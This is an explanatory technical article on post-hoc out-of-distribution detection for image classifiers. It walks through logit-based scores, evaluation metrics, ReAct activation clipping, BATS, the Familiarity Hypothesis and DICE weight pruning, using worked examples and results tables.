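# Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations to detect out-of-distribution inputs

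## What does a logit-based detector measure, and what can be changed after training?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. An image classifier with a fixed list of classes assigns one of them to any image, because its last step, the softmax, converts whatever numbers the network produces into probabilities that sum to one. It has no "none of these" option, and the top class often gets a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and the top digit got a probability of 91% on average.

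Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). A known object photographed in fog or drawn as a cartoon also departs from the training data, but a good classifier should still label it correctly, so most work on OOD detection excludes such cases and covers only unknown classes. The related field of open-set recognition has nearly the same aim. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), the two fields differ mostly in testing, since open-set researchers hold back some classes of one dataset, while OOD researchers usually bring in a different dataset.

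How a system should respond to an unfamiliar input depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions calling a human, steering towards a safe state, or making no prediction.

A post-hoc method adds out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to a network that has already been trained. The detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, it accepts the input as in-distribution (ID). Otherwise, it flags the input as OOD. Practitioners usually set λ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID data. They use only ID data for this because they can't know in advance which OOD inputs will appear after deployment.

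### From the image to the score

Take one photograph and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. The layers boil the photograph down to a vector h(x) of 2,048 numbers, the penultimate activations. None is negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero before this point. One linear layer remains. It has a weight matrix W, with a column for each class, and a bias vector b, and it produces the logits, one raw output per class:

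f(x) = Wᵀh(x) + b

The logit for class k is fₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖhᵢ + bₖ, where wᵢₖhᵢ is the contribution of unit i to class k and bₖ is a constant. A unit can raise the logit through a large activation hᵢ, a large weight wᵢₖ, or both.

Three scores come straight from the logits:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)
- Maximum logit: maxₖ fₖ
- Energy score: log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the first as a baseline. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argued for the second in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), and Liu, Owens and colleagues argued for the third in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign and then negate it for detection. The form above already includes that negation, so a higher value means the input is more likely ID. *Shaping Parameter Contribution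 Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same form.

The three scores satisfy log MSP = maximum logit − energy. Suppose a three-class network outputs the logits (5, 1, 0). The MSP is 0.976, the maximum logit is 5 and the energy is 5.02. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged but raises the other two scores by 3, because MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, while energy and maximum logit also depend on their overall level. Energy and maximum logit are close whenever one logit is much larger than the rest.

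Liu and colleagues argue that this level carries useful information that MSP discards. They give a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one image from that set and one picture of a house number. The MSPs are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies are 11.19 and 7.11. The pair was chosen to illustrate the point, however, and judging a score requires whole test sets and a way of counting errors.

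### Counting the errors

Accuracy is a poor measure of an OOD detector because a detector that accepts every input scores highly when OOD inputs are rare. Researchers report two other metrics instead.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 50%.

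Suppose twenty ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four OOD inputs score 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5. A threshold of 2 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, which is 95%. It also accepts the OOD inputs at 3.5 and 5.5, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher. This is true of 20 + 19 + 17 + 15 = 71 of the 80 pairs, so AUROC is about 89%.

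A detector can rank nearly nine in ten ID-OOD pairs correctly and still accept half the OOD inputs. The threshold for FPR95 is set among the lowest-scoring ID inputs, so a few hard ID images can shift it a lot. Changing the score can even improve FPR95 while worsening AUROC. With CIFAR-10 as ID and pictures of textures as OOD, Liu and colleagues found that switching from MSP to energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. Averaged over their six OOD sets, the switch reduced FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% and raised AUROC by about one point.

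MSP also becomes less reliable as the number of classes grows. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained one architecture on subsets of ImageNet, and the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A large set of classes contains many lookalikes, and the softmax spreads probability over them, so an ordinary ID photograph can get a low MSP just because its exact class is hard to determine. In their tests, using the maximum logit instead of MSP barely improved AUROC on CIFAR-10 (from 90.08% to 90.22%), but on ImageNet it cut average FPR95 from 41.3% to 35.8%.

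### The original ImageNet test

Huang and Li also assembled the test that most of the methods below started from. ImageNet-1k is the ID set, and the OOD images come from four sources. They picked 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, 50 nature-related scene classes from SUN and 50 scene classes from Places, all of which they judged absent from ImageNet. They sampled 10,000 images from each of these three sources. The fourth source is the full Textures dataset, which has 5,640 images of patterns.

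*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), the paper that introduced clipping to this field, reports results for the plain scores on this test with an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50. These results are the baseline for later gains.

| OOD test set | FPR95, MSP (%) | FPR95, energy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.99 | 55.72 |
| SUN | 70.83 | 59.26 |
| Places | 73.99 | 64.92 |
| Textures | 68.00 | 53.72 |
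| Average | 66.95 | 58.41 |

Energy performs best on average, though not on iNaturalist, but its average error rate is still bad, since it accepts 58.41% of the unfamiliar images. Some of those acceptances are not mistakes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several popular OOD sets for objects from ImageNet classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images they could judge, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images. ImageNet has a class for hay, for example, so a detector that accepts a picture of a hayfield for that reason is correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error. The absolute error rates on Places and Textures are therefore too high, and even a perfect detector could not reach zero on either.

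### What the scores respond to

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem than dirty test data. They argue that logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which label to assign, which is different from the chance that the input is OOD. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has features that separate the two animals. The scores can also mistake ID inputs for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network is rightly unsure of the label even though the picture is ID. The scores separated such photographs from a cleaned OOD set with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, their average FPR95 was above 60%.

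"Label uncertainty" describes MSP exactly but energy only in part, because two inputs can have identical label probabilities and very different energies, as the shifted logits above show. But Li and colleagues also tested energy and maximum logit, and both had the same problem. They report that all the scores do about as badly as chance on the "striped" class of Textures. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, the class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

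If an OOD image and an ID image produce the same penultimate activations h, no post-hoc score computed from h can separate them, however the activations are reshaped first. To see how near this limit is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD activations, which no real detector could do. Even that classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets. A non-linear classifier might do better, so the experiment only approximates the limit, but it suggests that some of the remaining error cannot be removed by any change to the last layer.

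Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose the Familiarity Hypothesis to explain why these scores work as well as they do. It holds that the scores detect the absence of familiar learned features rather than novelty itself. On this account, an unknown object activates fewer of the features the network has learned, so the activations are weaker and the logits are lower. This fits a finding in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that the length of the feature vector, used alone as a score without reference to any class, separated known from unknown classes remarkably well.

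If that is right, there is an obvious way for the scores to fail. An unfamiliar input might set off only a few units, but set them off so strongly that the total looks normal. A tiny example makes this concrete. Let there be ten units and one class, with every weight equal to 1 and a bias of 0, so that the logit is just the sum of the activations. Here are two invented inputs:

- ID: (1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), sum 6.5
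- OOD: (4.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), sum 6.0

With one class, energy and maximum logit both equal the logit, and MSP is useless because it is 1 for every input. The scores are 6.5 and 6.0, a small gap given that real ID inputs vary around their average. A single unit supplies two thirds of the logit in the OOD vector, while the largest unit in the ID vector supplies less than a fifth. Summing the units' contributions discards this difference. These numbers are made up to show the mechanism, and whether real OOD inputs have such uneven activations is an empirical question.

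### What can be altered without retraining

Between h and the score there are three places to intervene. All of them fit into one formula:

f′(x) = r(x) · (M∘W)ᵀ g(h(x)) + b

Here g is a function that changes individual activations, M is a matrix of zeros and ones that keeps or deletes individual weights (∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication), and r(x) is a single number that multiplies the result before the bias is added. If g leaves the activations unchanged, every entry of M is 1, and r(x) = 1, the formula gives the original logits.

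g changes the activation values. ReAct clips them by replacing every activation above a ceiling with the ceiling. ASH prunes them by setting a large share of each input's activations to zero, and some versions then rescale the rest. In the invented example, such a rule can treat the lone 4.0 differently from ten moderate values.

Changing the weights does not alter h. DICE keeps the weights that contribute most to the class outputs and prunes the rest (Sun, 2023, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*). Its mask M is the same for every input, whereas a rule for pruning activations can pick different units for each input. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) classes DICE as feature shaping, together with ReAct and ASH, although DICE does not change the features.

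Rescaling can help only if the factor differs from input to input. If the bias is zero, multiplying every input's logits by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the maximum-logit scores. The order of energy scores can shift slightly, but Liu and colleagues divided all logits by constants of up to 1,000 and found that larger constants made ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. SCALE computes the factor from the shape of the activation vector, so the score includes information about shape that the plain sum discards. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the factor as the sum of all activations divided by the sum of those above a given percentile.

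Altering the logits need not affect classification, because the detector alone can use the altered logits. The network computes h(x) once. The detector computes its score from the altered logits, and if the score falls below the threshold, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, the original h(x), W and b produce the label, so, as Sun and colleagues note, classification accuracy on accepted inputs is identical to that of the unmodified network. The extra computation is small, roughly a second pass through the final layer. Coverage does fall, because at the usual threshold the system also rejects one ID input in twenty.

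## Why does clipping large activations help?

ReAct, short for "rectified activations", uses about the simplest g that the formula above allows, a single ceiling c:

g(hᵢ) = min(hᵢ, c)

The weights don't change, and r(x) stays at 1. Some networks already capped activations at 6 during training, but Sun and colleagues were the first to apply a cap after training to make OOD inputs easier to spot.

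"ReAct: Out-of-distribution Detection With Rectified Activations" starts from a plot of the mean and standard deviation of each penultimate unit's activation in ResNet-50, first on ImageNet photographs and then on iNaturalist plant pictures. The means were roughly the same across units on ImageNet but varied a lot on the plants, where a few units had very high means. This long upper tail makes the distribution positively skewed. SUN, Places and Textures produced the same skew.

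The invented OOD vector, with its single 4.0, therefore resembles real OOD activations, at least in this network. But the plot shows averages over a whole test set, so it doesn't prove that each individual OOD image has a few spikes.

Clipping the two invented vectors at c = 1 gives:

- ID: (1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), sum 6.2
- OOD: (1.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), sum 3.0

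Clipping lowers the ID sum by 0.3 and the OOD sum by 3.0, all of it from one unit, which widens the gap between them from 0.5 to 3.2.

Sun and colleagues set c on a real network by pooling the activations of many ID images and taking the 90th percentile. For ResNet-50 this gives c = 1.00. The same ceiling applies to every unit and every input, and it clips on average about 205 of an ID image's 2,048 activations. They chose the 90th percentile from seven candidates by testing on images of random noise, without using the real OOD test sets.

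These are their FPR95 results on the original ImageNet test, with the energy score throughout. MobileNet-v2 is a smaller network designed for phones.

| OOD test set | ResNet-50, no clipping (%) | ResNet-50, ReAct (%) | MobileNet-v2, no clipping (%) | MobileNet-v2, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 59.50 | 42.40 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 62.65 | 47.69 |
| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 69.37 | 51.56 |
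| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 58.05 | 38.42 |
| Average | 58.41 | 31.43 | 62.39 | 45.02 |

On ResNet-50, clipping lowers the average error rate by 27 points and raises AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. It also improves MSP and other logit-based scores, though by less. The size of the gain depends on the pairing of network and test set. With ResNet-50, detection barely improves on Textures, but with MobileNet-v2 it improves more on Textures than on any other set.

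Other researchers have reproduced the main result. In *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reran ReAct and got a drop from 58.16% to 32.22% on ResNet-50, from 60.00% to 46.70% on MobileNet-v2 and from 50.85% to 35.45% on DenseNet-121. All three are convolutional networks, so the result may not hold for transformers.

Clipping helps less consistently on small images. Zhu and colleagues tested four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. Clipping lowered each network's average FPR95, but it raised the FPR95 of all four on one OOD set, Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of ordinary objects. In the worst case, FPR95 on that set rose from 15.18% to 22.80%.

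*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports an even less favourable result. It tests nine scores on two convolutional networks, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, using AUGRC, a risk measure where lower is better. Clipping at the 90th percentile worsened the mean AUGRC of every score on both networks, although it moved some scores, including energy, into the leading group in certain CIFAR-100 comparisons. The study clips the feature map before the last max-pooling layer rather than the penultimate vector, so the operation is slightly different.

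### How low should the ceiling go?

Sun and colleagues also tried other percentiles on ResNet-50. The accuracy column shows how often the network labels ImageNet photographs correctly if it uses the clipped activations instead of the original ones.

| Percentile p | Ceiling c | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | ∞ | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
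| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

The row for p = 99 is perhaps the most telling, because the ceiling affects one ID activation in a hundred, about 20 units per photograph, and leaves accuracy intact, yet FPR95 still falls by almost 14 points. A small number of very large activations must therefore cause much of the detection error.

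Setting the ceiling too low hurts detection. Lowering p from 90 to 65 only halves the ceiling, but it more than doubles FPR95, making it far worse than with no clipping. Accuracy is still 67.14% at p = 65, so the clipped activations retain most of the information about an ID image's class, but they have lost much more of the information the energy score uses to distinguish ID from OOD inputs.

The invented vectors give a rough idea of why. With c = 0.5 the sums are 4.0 and 2.0, so the gap shrinks from 3.2 to 2.0. With c = 0.1 the sums are 1.0 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2. ID inputs also get their high scores from strong activations, and a low ceiling clips those too. As c approaches zero, the clipped vector records only which units are active.

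The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of ceiling. ResNet-50 has four blocks of layers, and the results above come from clipping the output of the last one. Clipping the output of the third block instead gave an average FPR95 of 63.87%, the second 76.25% and the first 84.83%, all worse than the 58.41% without clipping. Sun and colleagues explain that early layers detect edges and simple patterns, which ID and OOD pictures share, so the activations in those layers differ little between the two.

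### The argument from averages

Sun and colleagues support the experiments with a small statistical model meant to show that clipping reduces OOD activations more than ID ones.

For ID inputs, they model each activation as a rectified Gaussian, which is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero. Every unit has the same μ and σ, consistent with the flat ID plot.

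The model for OOD activations has two steps. It first draws a typical level for each unit from a positively skewed distribution, then varies the unit's activation around that level from input to input. The activations pooled over all units form a lopsided bell curve, which the model represents with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution with peak μ, scale σ and skew parameter ε. The curve has width σ(1 + ε) to the left of the peak and σ(1 − ε) to the right, so a negative ε stretches the upper tail and ε = 0 gives an ordinary normal distribution. As before, negative draws become zero.

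The average amount that clipping removes is the average overshoot above the ceiling. For a ceiling above the peak, it works out as:

D = (1 − ε)²σφ(a) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)[1 − Φ(a)], where a = (c − μ) / ((1 − ε)σ)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Setting ε = 0 gives the in-distribution version. D grows as σ increases and as ε becomes more negative, so clipping reduces activations most when their distribution is wide and skewed upward.

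The table uses μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the values Sun and colleagues use in their illustration. It adds the mean activation before and after clipping, which follows from their other formulas.

| Activations | σ | ε | Mean before | Removed (D) | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, symmetric (ID-like) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Wide, symmetric | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Wide, skewed (OOD-like) | 1 | −0.4 | 1.18 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

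Clipping removes more than ten times as much from the OOD-like activations as from the ID-like ones, as intended. But the last column shows a gap in the argument, because in this example the OOD-like mean is higher than the ID-like mean both before and after clipping. If a logit were just the sum of the activations, OOD inputs would score higher than ID inputs in both cases, and clipping would only narrow the difference.

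The model explains why clipping should lower OOD scores more than ID scores, but not why ID scores are higher to begin with. On ResNet-50, the plain energy score already ranks ID above OOD in about 86% of pairs. This advantage probably comes from the network's weights. Training matches the activations of a dog picture to the weights of the dog class, whereas the model treats all units as interchangeable.

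### From activations to logits

The model describes activations, but the detector uses logits. To connect the two, Sun and colleagues assume that clipping lowers the average activation by δ more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, with the same δ for every unit. The average logit of class k then falls by an extra δ · Σᵢwᵢₖ for OOD inputs, which means it falls more than for ID inputs if the weights of class k have a positive sum and less if the sum is negative.

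The argument therefore works only if each class's weights have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues say they can assume this without loss of generality, because adding a positive constant to every entry of W leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

That is true of the probabilities. But energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, so adding a constant a to the weights changes the score:

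log Σₖ exp(fₖ + a · Σᵢhᵢ) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ) + a · Σᵢhᵢ

The added sum varies by input, so the result is a different detector, whose score mixes the old energy with the total activation.

In the invented example, a = 0.1 adds 0.65 to the ID score and 0.60 to the OOD score before clipping. After clipping, it adds 0.62 and 0.30, which widens the gap by another 0.32. Sun and colleagues report that adding a constant to W and then clipping improves detection on real data, and they count this as support for the theory. It may be, but the extra term alone could also produce the improvement.

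The assumption is also unlikely to hold in an ordinary network without the added constant. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, point out that if training starts from small weights and keeps pulling them towards zero, as is standard, each unit's weights across the classes sum to almost exactly zero. The class sums must then also add up to about zero, so they can't all be positive.

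Sun and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that their experiments don't rely on it. The measured gains don't depend on the proof either. But the proof covers only a special case, which doesn't include the pre-trained ResNet-50 that produced the results.

The uniform δ is also a simplification, because only a few units spike in the original plot. The weights on those units determine how clipping changes a logit. If the unit at 4.0 has a weight of −0.5 for some class, its contribution is −2.0 before clipping and −0.5 after, so clipping raises that logit by 1.5. Whether the energy of an OOD input falls depends on the weights between its spiking units and the classes with the highest logits.

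### An explanation from variance

Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They divide each unit's values into typical ones, which are common in training, and extreme ones, which are rare. They argue that a classifier handles extreme values badly, whether the input is ID or OOD, because it was trained on few of them.

BATS clips each unit to its typical range. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit during training to a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ. BATS takes these two numbers from the trained network, so it needs no extra data. It then gives each unit its own lower and upper limits, μ − λσ and μ + λσ, where λ is a setting. *TSRE* (2025) also distinguishes clipping methods with a fixed threshold, such as ReAct, from those that use a typical set, such as BATS.

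If the values for ID data are normally distributed, clipping leaves 92% of their variance at λ = 2 and 52% at λ = 1. Clipping also introduces bias, meaning a shift in the average activation after negative values become zero. Zhu and colleagues' formula gives a shift of less than 0.01σ at λ = 2 and about 0.08σ at λ = 1. A moderate λ thus removes a good deal of variance with only a small shift, while a very small λ distorts ID and OOD activations alike. This matches the rise and fall in ReAct's sweep of p.

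BATS also had a lower average FPR95 than ReAct in their tests, with 27.11% against 32.22% on ResNet-50 and 41.09% against 46.70% on MobileNet-v2. Separate limits for each unit therefore seem worthwhile. They may also be safer in early layers, where BATS did little harm. Limiting only the first block raised FPR95 from 58.16% with no clipping to 59.08%, while limiting only the third lowered it to 53.84%.

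The variance argument is also incomplete, because its calculation includes no OOD distribution and so can't show that ID and OOD scores move apart. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, so lowering unusually high ID scores doesn't improve it by itself. Reducing the variance of the activations helps only if it raises the lowest ID scores or if OOD scores fall at the same time. The argument from averages explains why OOD scores would fall, so the two explanations may well be complementary.

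*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the most useful transformation of a feature, given assumed distributions for ID and OOD data. With strong regularisation, the derived transformation flattened out at large values, as clipping does, for every OOD distribution in the study. For OOD distributions with heavier tails, it also pushed small values to zero, which ReAct doesn't do.

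### Where do the spikes come from?

None of this explains why unfamiliar inputs should produce unusually large activations in the first place. Sun and colleagues suspect batch normalisation. For each unit z, such a layer computes

γ · (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

where γ and β are learned. The mean and standard deviation come from the training data, and the network keeps using the stored values after training. For OOD images they may be badly off. Suppose a unit has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 on the training data, but averages 4 on some unfamiliar kind of picture. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 0.5 turns an ordinary value for those pictures into a 4, where correct statistics would have given about 0.

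To test this, they recomputed the statistics on a batch of OOD images and used those for the OOD images instead. The uneven pattern disappeared, and the units had nearly constant means, much as they do for ID data. Detection became close to perfect on three of the four sets:

| OOD test set | AUROC, energy (%) | AUROC, ReAct (%) | AUROC, energy with OOD statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 96.22 | 99.59 |
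| SUN | 85.89 | 94.20 | 99.09 |
| Places | 82.86 | 91.58 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 89.80 | 91.43 |

The paper's version of this table has the SUN and Places labels the other way round. That looks like a mistake, because the ReAct and plain-energy figures under each label match the other dataset in the paper's main results, which the table above follows. Sun's doctoral thesis has the same labels as the paper's table.

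The experiment is good evidence that mismatched statistics cause the spikes in this network, but weaker evidence that the spikes cause the detection errors. Recomputing the statistics changes the processing throughout the network, and only for the OOD images. The two groups of images therefore effectively go through two different networks, which alone could make them easier to separate. The procedure also requires knowing which images are OOD. Sun and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic and treat it as an upper bound for ReAct.

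Batch normalisation can't be the whole cause, however. Sun and colleagues also tested networks trained with two alternatives. Group normalisation computes its statistics from the input itself, and weight normalisation rescales the weights rather than the activations. Neither relies on stored averages of the training activations, so there is nothing to mismatch in the same way. The OOD activations were still more chaotic than the ID ones, and clipping still helped:

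| Normalisation | Average FPR95, no clipping (%) | Average FPR95, ReAct (%) | Average AUROC, no clipping (%) | Average AUROC, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 66.28 | 51.58 | 85.38 | 87.48 |
| Weight | 50.34 | 26.80 | 87.62 | 93.76 |

Clipping helps noticeably less with group normalisation, and on Textures it lowered AUROC from 83.22% to 81.76%, although FPR95 improved. With weight normalisation, clipping reduced FPR95 on Textures from 61.65% to 13.74%, the largest improvement on any dataset in these experiments.

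Sun and colleagues explain the pattern in these other networks only in general terms, saying that every network adapts to its ID data and its activations behave abnormally on other data. They also cite earlier work showing that networks of this type, which set negative values to zero, can produce arbitrarily high activations for inputs far from the training data. That work shows that spikes are possible, but not why ordinary photographs of plants would cause them.

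### Too much activation, or too little?

ReAct treats OOD inputs as a problem of excess. The Familiarity Hypothesis points the other way, to familiar features that are missing.

Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on six of the ten classes and holding back the other four. They counted how many of each image's penultimate activations exceeded various thresholds. Images of known classes averaged about ten activations above 1, and images of the held-back classes averaged about six. Images of the held-back classes had fewer at all but the very smallest thresholds plotted, up to about 4.

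This result doesn't fit the spike explanation well. If unknown inputs regularly activated a few units very strongly, they should overtake the known ones at high thresholds, and they didn't. But Sun and colleagues' test was very different. It used different networks, and its unknown inputs, such as plants and textures, came from other datasets, while the unknown classes here come from the same collection of small images as the known ones. Spikes may be common when the whole style of picture changes and rare when only the object does.

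In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer examined which features go missing. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on those and seven new kinds, using photographs in which the outline of each object is known. They then blurred only the object. If blurring lowers a unit's activation, the unit responds to something on the object. If the unit also has a positive weight for the class, they count it as a "positive presence" feature, meaning that its presence raises the class's logit.

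They then compared each feature's contribution on an unknown image with its average contribution on known images of the predicted class. For the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, weaker positive presence features accounted for a drop of 6.2 in the logit. The other three kinds of feature accounted for 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Over all 857 unknown images, positive presence features explained almost all the variation in the score. The unknown images with the highest scores activated these features more than a typical known image does, and the detector misses them.

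This is fairly direct evidence about how the maximum logit works, though the detector was poor, with an AUROC of only 0.67.

Dietterich and Guyer also derived predictions from the hypothesis. One is that hiding a known object should make it look unknown. When they blurred the known objects but not the unknown ones, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely above chance. Another is that training on additional classes should help, because the network then learns more features. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes, training on 80 others as well raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the original ten logits. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the second is weak evidence for it, since more varied training data tends to improve a network anyway.

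The two accounts can be reconciled. In the invented vectors, six ID activations are at least 0.5, but only two OOD activations are. The OOD input therefore lacks most of the familiar features, consistent with the Familiarity Hypothesis. The plain sum doesn't show this because one unit at 4.0 makes up for the shortfall. Clipping activations at 1 limits how much any one unit can add, so the sum depends more on how many units are active. On this reading, OOD inputs can be detected because they lack familiar features, and ReAct helps by clipping the large activations that obscure this.

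That explanation is plausible but untested. Sun and colleagues didn't count active units, and Dietterich and Guyer didn't clip activations. The explanation would also have to be consistent with later methods that do well while leaving the largest activations unchanged or even amplifying them.

Later work mostly supports the familiarity hypothesis, though some of the evidence is weak. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that energy and maximum logit tended to do best across a range of small-image tests. They attribute this to both scores responding to the overall size of the activation vector. When they projected the activations down to two dimensions, for CIFAR-10 and for a set of bird species, the ID points lay further from the origin, as they expected. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that OOD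 images are harder to detect when they share more features with the training images. This agrees with the hypothesis but is only weak evidence for it, because hardly any theory of OOD detection would predict the opposite.

Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, studied networks trained to produce small activations for a set of example outliers. When the outliers resembled some of the known classes, the activations for those classes also shrank, and the networks classified them less accurately. Activation size seems to depend on visual resemblance rather than on whether a class is known.

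Unknown inputs don't always have weaker activations. The clearest evidence comes from *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which compares the length of the feature vector across many ImageNet models. For natural OOD images such as those in NINCO, the cleaned test set that Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled, the vectors tended to be even longer than for ImageNet images. This doesn't refute the Familiarity Hypothesis, because a few very large activations can make a vector long even when most familiar features are absent. But it does make length alone an unreliable sign of familiarity, and clipping ought to be useful when OOD vectors are long.

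The logits also leave some useful information in the penultimate activations unused. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) trained a separate classifier to tell known from unknown classes using only these activations. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of the classes it had to reject, so it shows what is achievable in principle and is not a practical detector. With six known CIFAR-10 classes, it reached an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.776 for the maximum logit. With 80 known CIFAR-100 classes, the figures were 0.789 and 0.717.

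So the activations contain signs of novelty that the maximum logit misses. When Garrepalli also trained the underlying network on the unknown CIFAR-10 classes, the same kind of classifier reached 0.987. Some of the information is missing because the network never learned the relevant features, as Dietterich and Guyer would expect, and clipping cannot restore it. The rest is present in the activations, but the usual weighted sum does not reveal it.

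## What does removing weights achieve that clipping activations does not?

Clipping limits a unit's activation in the same way for every class. But the activation affects each class's logit through a separate weight, so it can be good evidence for one class and meaningless for another. Clipping also leaves moderate activations unchanged, however many of them an unfamiliar input produces.

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, looked at contributions instead. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted every unit's contribution to the "airplane" logit. For airplane photographs, only some of the units contributed much. Pictures of house numbers triggered many of the other units too, and the contributions varied widely from picture to picture. DICE, short for "directed sparsification", removes the weights that let such units affect the logit. It has four steps:

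1. Run ID training images through the network and average each unit's contribution to each class. This gives the contribution matrix V, in which Vᵢₖ is the average of wᵢₖhᵢ(x).
2. Rank all the entries of V together. The largest get a 1 in the mask M and the rest get a 0. The setting p is the fraction of weights that get a 0.
3. For each new input, compute the logits as (M∘W)ᵀh(x) + b.
4. Compute the energy score from these logits.

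The weights are the same for every image, so Vᵢₖ is wᵢₖ times the average activation of unit i. Activations are never negative in these networks, so Vᵢₖ can be negative only if wᵢₖ is.

ResNet-50 has about 2.05 million weights in its final layer. Sun and Li use p = 0.7 there, which leaves about 614 weights per class on average. For their CIFAR networks they use p = 0.9, which leaves about 34 of 342 weights per class on average. They chose these values of p by testing on images of random noise, the same method used to choose ReAct's setting.

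Here is an invented layer with three units, two classes and no biases:

| Unit | Average ID activation | Weight to A | Contribution to A | Weight to B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.6 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

With p = 0.5, DICE keeps the entries 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. Class A keeps units 1 and 3, and class B keeps only unit 2. This mask differs between the classes but stays the same for every input.

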